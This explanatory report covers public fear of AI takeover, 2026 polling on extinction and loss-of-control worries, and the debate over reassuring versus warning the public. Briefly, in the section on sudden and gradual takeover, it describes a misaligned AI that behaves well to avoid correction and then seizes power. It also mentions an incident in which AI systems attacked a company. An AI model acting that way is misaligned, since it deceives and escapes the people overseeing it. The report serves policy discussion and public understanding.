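# Public fear of AI takeover and how officials and industry leaders can address it

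## What is the fear of AI takeover, and what is the proposed answer to it?

AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than humans, hold decisive control over society. The systems might seize that control, or people might gradually hand it over. Film-makers have used the idea since at least *Metropolis* in 1927, but it is now also a matter of government policy. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that humans can lose control of AI systems and called on companies and governments to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, said they shared his concerns. President Donald Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated.

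Many members of the public and some people in government share this worry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Others think the fear is misplaced, and some of them believe officials and companies should calm it by explaining what AI does now.

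### Sudden and gradual takeover

Accounts of a sudden AI takeover usually begin with a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what people want. The system may behave well for a time to avoid correction, then abruptly seize power in a way that nobody can reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats this as the conventional picture of AI catastrophe and contrasts it with newer scenarios in which people lose control slowly.

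*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow form of takeover in detail. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems cannot run without people. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas all want wages, and the shopper has money to spend because somebody pays for their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national output goes to pay for labour.

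Suppose AI then does most of this work better and more cheaply. Wages stop flowing to most households, and firms have less reason to produce what households want. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. These pressures reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to plot anything. The outcomes range from people staying well off but no longer directing the economy to people being unable to afford necessities.

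Jedlička doubts the gradual scenarios. He argues that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies organise, strike and legislate. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect competitors to displace anyone who resists, and they think AI could make it harder for people to coordinate. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work and does not affect the definition.

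Job loss, surveillance and misuse are separate harms from an AI takeover, though each could accompany one. The difference is who holds control afterwards. An economy could shed millions of jobs while voters and elected governments still decided what to do about it. People could also live comfortably on a basic income but decide almost nothing. When police track citizens with face recognition, or a small elite owns all the best AI, humans are exercising power over other humans. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen is misusing a tool. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly lists loss of control among malfunctions, apart from misuse, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

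"Loss of control" is a looser term than takeover. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the same report describes a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Such a situation could be small in scale. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack was serious, and The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) lists it among the reasons for the recent alarm, but it did not put machines in charge of society. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already occur, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. People who agree on the facts of an incident can therefore still disagree on whether humans lost control.

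### Perceived and realised risk

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad people judge a harm to be. Realised risk is harm that has already happened and been documented. A family whose house has never burned has no realised fire risk, but they may worry about the old wiring or never think about it. Someone has to inspect the wiring to find out whether it is sound, because neither the family's worry nor the absence of past fires settles that.

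No AI takeover has happened, so the realised risk is zero on this measure too. The dispute is about how accurately people perceive a danger that, if it exists, is still in the future.

Perceptions also have effects, even when they are inaccurate. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause social upheaval whether or not such AI ever arrives. If he is right, officials have reason to care about the fear even if they think it is baseless.

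### The proposal

The idea of calming the fear by talking about everyday government AI rests on four claims:

1. The public fears an AI takeover.
2. AI in government mostly does ordinary work, such as handling permits or defending networks.
3. Hearing about that work would lower the fear.
4. Lowering the fear would be good.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. People who learn that a tax office uses AI only to sort letters may still fear what a far more capable system will do in ten years, or they may calm down when they shouldn't. Surveys can show what people fear, inventories can show what agencies do with AI, and experiments can show how listeners react. But whether less fear would be good depends on the size of the danger and on what the fear leads people to do.

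*Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) gives the fullest academic account of this fear. It takes the low estimates of extinction risk in one forecasting exercise as a sign that the threat of complete takeover is small, and attributes public worry mainly to a lack of education about AI and its limits. Limited first-hand experience adds to the worry, as do news coverage that dwells on lawsuits and harms and nearly a century of films, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*, that mostly portray AI as a menace. Many people also equate AI with robots, although much AI has no body and many robots contain no AI. On this account, people who rarely use AI, know little about it and see mostly bad news are the most likely to see an existential threat.

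Hilliard and colleagues observe that people tend to dread general-purpose AI, which has no fixed job, and think better of AI with a definite task, such as helping doctors with a diagnosis. When a system has no clear purpose, people have to guess what it will do and who will answer for it. Talking about concrete uses, especially those with an obvious public benefit, would remove some of this guesswork and so might ease anxiety. This is a hypothesis drawn from general psychology, and their article contains no new data. Their evidence on the effect of experience with AI is suggestive at best. Regular users of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) are far more often optimistic about it than non-users, but this may be because optimists are readier to use it.

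Hilliard and colleagues propose assurance and monitoring, education, and civic engagement. Assurance means checking that AI systems behave as they should. They ask developers to explain their systems, monitor them throughout their working life and reduce the risks they find. They want policymakers to pass AI laws and train themselves in the subject, and judges to hold violators to account. They ask individuals to learn the limits of the tools they use, look for balanced reporting and join the public discussion, and academics to study whether self-governance and legislation actually raise trust. They call their paper "an attempt at calming anxiety", but they also want to reduce actual harm, and cite Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which was biased against women. They describe misaligned AI as a first step towards humanity's loss of agency. Hilliard and Kazim list their affiliation as Holistic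 AI, a company that sells AI governance services, a field that stands to gain from the assurance they recommend.

The Centre for Public Impact's *It's time to demystify the use of AI in government* applies a related argument to the state. Danny Buerkli wrote the essay well before today's systems, when Sophia, a humanoid robot granted Saudi citizenship, was making headlines. He complains of hype and horror in equal measure. He worries that citizens who distrust government AI will turn against it, and that everyone will then lose the better services it could bring. To prevent this, he argues, governments have to build AI "with citizens rather than to them" and open it to outside scrutiny; he does not think publicity will be enough. His example is a police force in Durham, in the north-east of England, which from 2012 developed a tool to help custody officers judge how likely a suspect was to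 reoffend. The force published details of the model and had Cambridge University researchers review how well it worked. Buerkli cares so much about legitimacy because tools like this affect how the police treat people.

MeriTalk's *Responsible AI in Government* (2026) reports a milder version from a conference in Washington on 10 November 2026. Corey Woods, the mayor of Tempe, Arizona, acknowledged public concern and said government leaders should explain what AI can do for people, such as helping small businesses that cannot afford a specialist to guide them through the permit process. A speaker from Anthropic pointed to cyber defence and the rewriting of old government software, and urged agencies to separate low-stakes tasks from decisions that need close scrutiny. OpenAI's speaker stressed keeping people in control. In MeriTalk's account, none of them presented this as an answer to fears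 of takeover. The National Interest's *Don't Tell Hollywood* makes the equivalent argument about military AI, calling the AI in today's drone programmes "a far cry" from the machines of *Terminator*.

James Lewis, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rejects the fear itself. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and lists earlier ones. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. The one exception he makes is nuclear war, which he considers a real existential threat and the template for the imaginary ones since. He attributes the appeal of such stories to lost faith in democratic government and an internet that rewards frightening claims.

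In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, written when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was new, Lewis objects to the policy that follows from the fear of AI takeover. He expects rules based on "predictions of potential harm, not actual harm" to stifle innovation. He likens the fear to the seventeenth-century belief in witches, which many educated people also held. He writes that killer robots do not exist, although automated air defence does. Lewis says little about whether information would ease the fear. He would rather have governments discuss how to share the wealth that AI creates.

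Trump has used the same argument from past alarms. In a post of 21 September 2026, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he said that the people now predicting death by AI had also predicted it from global warming. A week earlier, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a call that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China's hands’* (2026). Trump flatly denies the danger, whereas Hilliard and colleagues propose education. He says he resists the fear because of competition with China.

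### The case that the fear is justified

Opponents of this approach hold that the fear is justified and that the way to address it is to reduce the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. "If they get there, everyone dies," they write of the companies racing to build it. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they want policy to be grounded in the facts of the situation, "not in safe-seeming messaging".

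They wrote that page for allies who privately fear extinction but prefer to talk in public about deepfakes or job loss. They give four reasons against doing so. First, listeners notice when a speaker is holding something back, and stop trusting the speaker. Second, the caution is unnecessary, because elected officials have been receptive to blunt warnings. Third, measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to persuade people gradually. The point about trust would also apply to an official who talks about permits while privately worrying about something worse.

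Both camps blame poor public understanding, but they expect opposite results from improving it. Hilliard and colleagues think people would fear AI less if they learned more about it. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that the main obstacle to people recognising the threat "is getting them to understand it".

Some who take this view work in the industry, or did until recently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He considers the risk from present models low, but worries about superintelligence that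 emerges once AI systems improve themselves. A list of what today's models do in government offices would not address that worry.

Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, describes a hidden motive for his own earlier calm, whereas Lewis looks for hidden motives behind alarm. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He now concludes, "We need to slow down."

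One can also defend the fear without believing in a machine uprising. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, dismiss "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity" and worry instead about what people will do with autonomous weapons. They follow the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that fear is useful because it alerts people to fatal threats in time to avoid them. They point out that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms-control agreements, and they hope that fear of military AI will do the same for limits on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

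## How many people fear an AI takeover, and how strongly?

The proposal to calm the public is based on the assumption that people are afraid. This is broadly true in the United States, where several polls from autumn 2026 found that most people think AI could endanger humanity. However, the share who count as fearful depends heavily on the question, ranging from 17% to 77%. Pollsters also rarely ask about takeover itself and usually ask about human extinction instead. A takeover might not cause extinction, and people could cause extinction without an AI takeover.

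### The American polls of autumn 2026

Most of these polls came soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

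Politico's poll was a week earlier, from 13 to 15 September, when the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which together make up the 63% in the headline result. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That title overstates the result, because the largest group within the 63% chose "moderate", and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

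Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure of the autumn. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 11% were not concerned at all.

In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. This was the poll question closest to takeover because it mentioned control.

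The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of people in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. That was the lowest figure among the risks they were asked to rate. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

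The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the speed is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

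CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI development completely, partly because most thought the country had to keep ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop development until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow it down. When Politico asked about a pause to reduce risks, 48% supported it and 31% opposed it.

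Wanting AI to progress more slowly is weak evidence that someone fears a takeover, because people want this for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP reporters that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI that he didn't have "anything I can do to control it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A poll that asks only about the speed of AI development doesn't show which of these worries is behind an answer.

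### How the wording changes the answer

Two YouGov surveys on what sounds like the same subject produced very different results. In the first, released in December 2025, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Four months later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were about "the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end of the human race", and 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat).

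Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much over one winter, but the questions differ in two ways. People can agree that something "could" happen if they think it is merely possible, whereas "will" suggests that it actually happens. A threat to humanity is also a broader idea than the end of the human race, since it can include mass unemployment or a war.

Figures are lower still when polls ask about likelihood. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

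| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 77% | YouGov, December 2025, in Axios |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026, in Blaze Media |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, in CNA |
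| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% | YouGov, April 2026 |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument, June 2026, in Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September 2026, in Blaze Media |

The same person can count as fearful in one poll and not in another without being inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives as a minimum, would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is terrible. They might choose "moderate" or "significant" for Politico. But they would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely, because they think it probably won't happen.

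Questions about concern are also ambiguous, because some people answer based on how likely they think the outcome is and others based on how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity might reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned", so nobody can infer their probability estimate from the answer.

Another YouGov result suggests that many people have no settled view. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology", without naming one, would end the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% when it asked about AI. The broader question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so it should have worried at least as many people. Sampling error could explain the small gap, but it is odd that including nuclear weapons did not visibly raise the figure.

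People also fear AI less than some other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. Both polls predate the alarm of autumn 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

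Very few voters treat the danger as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two, and this group made up a quarter of all voters. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is one possible reading. Some may not really believe the answer they gave about extinction. Others may think the danger is decades away or that Congress can do nothing about it, and may put immediate concerns such as rent first. The poll also predates the incidents and warnings of the summer and autumn.

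### People misusing AI, and AI acting on its own

People who fear that AI will destroy humanity may be picturing a machine that escapes control, or a dictator or terrorist with a powerful machine. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

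Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents is also among Quinnipiac's 73% who are concerned about human survival, they make up less than half of that group. The rest either worry more about people misusing AI or have no clear view. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, similarly said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

The share of Americans who fear a takeover may be larger than a third, because a forced choice shows only which of two worries is greater, and someone who has both still has to pick one. When CBS asked about each separately, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since both groups are majorities, at least some Americans must have both fears.

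A promise that humans will stay in charge of AI addresses the fear of autonomous agents, but it won't reassure people who fear the humans in charge. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Quinnipiac's choice also leaves out a gradual takeover, in which no agent attacks anybody. People express more worry in response to questions that come closer to this scenario than to questions about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and another 23% were somewhat concerned, while only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

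Fear of a gradual takeover may not explain all of these answers. A respondent may have been thinking of an employer whose software rejects job applicants, or of teenagers who ask a chatbot what to wear. People also want humans involved in quite ordinary matters. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked respondents how they would want medical scans read if an AI tool had proved more accurate, and 81% wanted AI and a human together, while 3% wanted AI alone. Still, loss of human control over decisions seems to trouble more Americans than extinction does, and it is the part of the fear most directly relevant to how governments use AI.

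### Has the fear grown?

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys give only a snapshot. Comparing results from different pollsters can mislead, since changing "could" to "will" in a question can move the result by 30 points. Only questions repeated with the same wording can show a trend, and few of those are about AI takeover or extinction.

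YouGov has the longest series of polls on concern that AI could end the human race. It asked 20,810 adults about this in April 2023 (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and 1,989 that November. Later rounds had around 1,100 respondents each. MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reports the results for March and June 2025. Since late 2024, YouGov has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, so fear of extinction can be compared with general opinion.

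| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Fear of extinction was about as common in April 2026 as in April 2023, with a dip in between. It moved with general opinion, rising in the first half of 2025 and then levelling off. However, the series is weakened by changes in what came before the question. It was the third of three questions in 2023, but in 2026 it came at the end of a long survey, after questions about deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the use of deadly force, which could have put people in a darker mood.

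In October 2026, after the alarm of September, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, researchers had resigned in public and the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown. A majority seems to have thought loss of control possible before any of this happened. But the question doesn't measure how strongly people fear it, so someone who already thought in 2025 that AI could get out of control, and has since become much more afraid, would give the same answer in both polls.

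YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The national figure in April 2026 was close to that of 2023, so much of the increase among liberals may have come over the summer, although falling concern among moderates could have hidden an earlier increase.

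Other polls also suggest that the subject is becoming partisan. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings between the two polls may have influenced his supporters, but the pollsters use different samples and questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in late September. CBS, however, found that views did not closely follow party or age. Politico's figures fall in between, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

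General opinion of AI has been fairly steady during 2026. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 Americans twice, in February or March and again in June or July. Across the full samples, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. The survey can detect real shifts, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. But Annenberg did not ask about takeover, and its second round ended on 19 July, well before the September warnings.

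In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in September, after those warnings, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a three-point rise in samples of this size could easily be chance.

Attitudes to AI have clearly worsened over a longer period. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years. Adults under 30 have continued to grow more negative. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of them think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024.

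Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers left almost no room for such people. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, about 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, so the similarity between the two polls' overall figures doesn't establish that opinion stayed the same.

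### Other countries

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada. In each country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. Support for pausing the development of more powerful systems ranged from 45% to 51%.

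Americans stand out mainly because more of them think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States, 17% thought so, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, so the other five averaged about 11%. The broader worry is equally common in countries without a leading AI company. It may be growing in Britain, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September.

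All six countries are rich and Western. People in China and Indonesia have tended to view AI more favourably, but that doesn't mean fewer of them fear extinction. A person can expect AI to improve their work and their children's schooling and also think it might one day get out of control. Many Americans feel both hope and fear. In a CBS survey, they were optimistic about medical discoveries, but most also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

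### Experts and people who know AI well

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on 2024 surveys, found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, but only a quarter of the public did. The two groups agreed on some issues; for example, 55% of each group were highly worried about bias.

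Pew asked the experts about daily life, jobs and misinformation but not about takeover or extinction, so their answers don't show whether people who understand AI fear a takeover. An expert may be excited about better cancer diagnosis and still think, as Hubinger does, that a later system could kill everyone. The experts also answered two years before the events of 2026.

Surveys of the public separate these attitudes better. In Annenberg's summer round, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Familiarity seems to go with a better opinion of AI in general, but not with less fear of extinction. In YouGov's poll from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. In YouGov's poll that did not name a specific technology,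 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all adults.

These figures fit poorly with Hilliard and colleagues' view that the fear comes mainly from a lack of education. However, people who claim to know a great deal about AI may not, and people who are already frightened may read more about it.

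## Where does the fear come from?

People fear AI takeover partly because of what it would be like and partly because of how they hear about it. Psychologists have studied both influences since the 1970s, at first mostly for hazards such as nuclear power. Their work helps explain why a danger that has never hurt anyone can frighten people more than one that kills thousands every year.

### Dread and the unknown

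Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths is no worse than one certain death. Most people don't think about danger this way. To learn how they do, psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales, such as how new or controllable each one was, and looked for patterns in the answers. Paul Slovic, who did much of this research, warned in his review *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-meant policies may fail if their makers don't understand how people think about risk.

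Slovic explained most of the ratings with two dimensions, dread and the unknown. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods for analysing decisions, lists what goes into each. People dread a risk when they cannot control it, when it could kill many people at once, when some bear the danger while others benefit, and when it is growing. A risk counts as unknown when people cannot observe it, when it is new, when scientists do not understand it, and when its harm is delayed.

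A sudden AI takeover has almost all of these features:

- **Control.** Losing control is what a takeover means, and a person who never touches a chatbot is as exposed as anyone else.
- **Scale.** It would affect everyone at once and might kill them.
- **Fairness.** A few companies earn the money while everybody runs the risk.
- **Growth.** Each new generation of models is more capable than the last.
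- **Visibility.** Nobody can see an AI system's goals by looking at it.
- **Knowledge.** The technology is new, the harm lies in the future and experts disagree about it.

This would put takeover high on both dread and the unknown. A gradual takeover should score lower on dread, since people might live through it in comfort, but at least as high on the unknown, since they might not notice it happening. These placements are inferences from the features of a takeover, not measurements.

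The closest thing to a measurement is the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, that Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) report in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. People rated each source on nine scales of the kind Slovic used. Together the scales accounted for about 82% of the differences in how risky people thought the sources were. The ratings gave good support for dread as a dimension, but not for the unknown. Whether a risk was new, or known to the people exposed to it, was at least as closely related to dread as to a separate second dimension. AI's unfamiliarity may therefore matter mainly because it adds to dread. However, people rated "artificial intelligence" in general, which includes spam filters as well as superintelligence.

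*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) used the same tradition to compare how experts and the public judge AI. According to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the sample was 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. Earlier research on other technologies had found that people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe, although a very useful drug, for example, can have terrible side effects. If people judge AI the same way, someone who finds a chatbot helpful may conclude that AI is not dangerous without having learned anything about the danger.

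Dread can be reasonable, especially when nobody could undo the harm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that some public reactions reflect legitimate concerns that the engineers' formula leaves out, such as who had a say in taking the risk.

### What comes easily to mind

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This often works, because common things are easy to remember. But murders make the news more often than fatal heart attacks, so most people overestimate how many people are murdered and underestimate how many die of heart attacks. Kasperson and colleagues note that people's estimates of the main causes of death vary with how much media coverage each cause gets.

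Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people may instead think of a scene from a film or a news story about an AI agent that broke into a company's computers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that language that treats AI as a person with wishes and plans could make such scenes easier to picture, but adds that researchers still need to test whether this affects people's fears.

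Availability cannot fully explain the fear. Robots killing everyone are much easier to picture than committees slowly losing influence to software. Yet in YouGov's April 2026 poll, three times as many Americans were very concerned about a decline of human oversight as about the end of the human race. People may have everyday examples of declining oversight, such as an automated phone line that won't put them through to a person.

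### How an alarm grows or fades

Kasperson and colleagues proposed the idea of "social amplification of risk" to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They compared society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends receive signals about an event, strengthen or weaken them, and pass them on. People then respond, for example by protesting or demanding new laws, and the effects of these responses can start the process again.

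Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They expected that the radiation it released would probably kill nobody, but the accident brought stricter rules, more opposition to nuclear power and ruinous costs for the plant's owner. The effects can also reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales, including theirs, fell by more than 25%.

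Society can also make a danger seem smaller than it is. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon in homes as well-documented dangers that the public took too lightly in the 1980s. People who think the fear of AI takeover is justified could say the same of AI in the years before 2026, and cite Yoshua Bengio's account of playing down his colleagues' warnings.

Kasperson and colleagues identify four properties of information that help to amplify a risk: how much of it there is, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries. AI takeover gets heavy news coverage, well-known scientists disagree about it, the scenario ends in human extinction, and the Terminator is a widely recognized symbol of it. Kasperson and colleagues also doubt that reassurance can cancel out frightening messages, even when coverage is balanced. They cite the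 physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

The framework is useful mainly as a list of places to look for the sources of fear, because it can describe almost any outcome after the fact. Public panic can be attributed to society amplifying the risk, and indifference to society attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything.

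### Fiction

Films are the most popular explanation for the fear. Hilliard and colleagues name 17 films as examples of AI as a threat, though the list includes *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*, whose robots are friendly. They link this film tradition to what they call "mass hysteria", citing the almost 34,000 people who signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training, but signing such a letter is hardly hysterical.

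Many people have seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, describes a common film plot in which humans look down on self-aware machines that want to survive, and the machines then threaten humanity.

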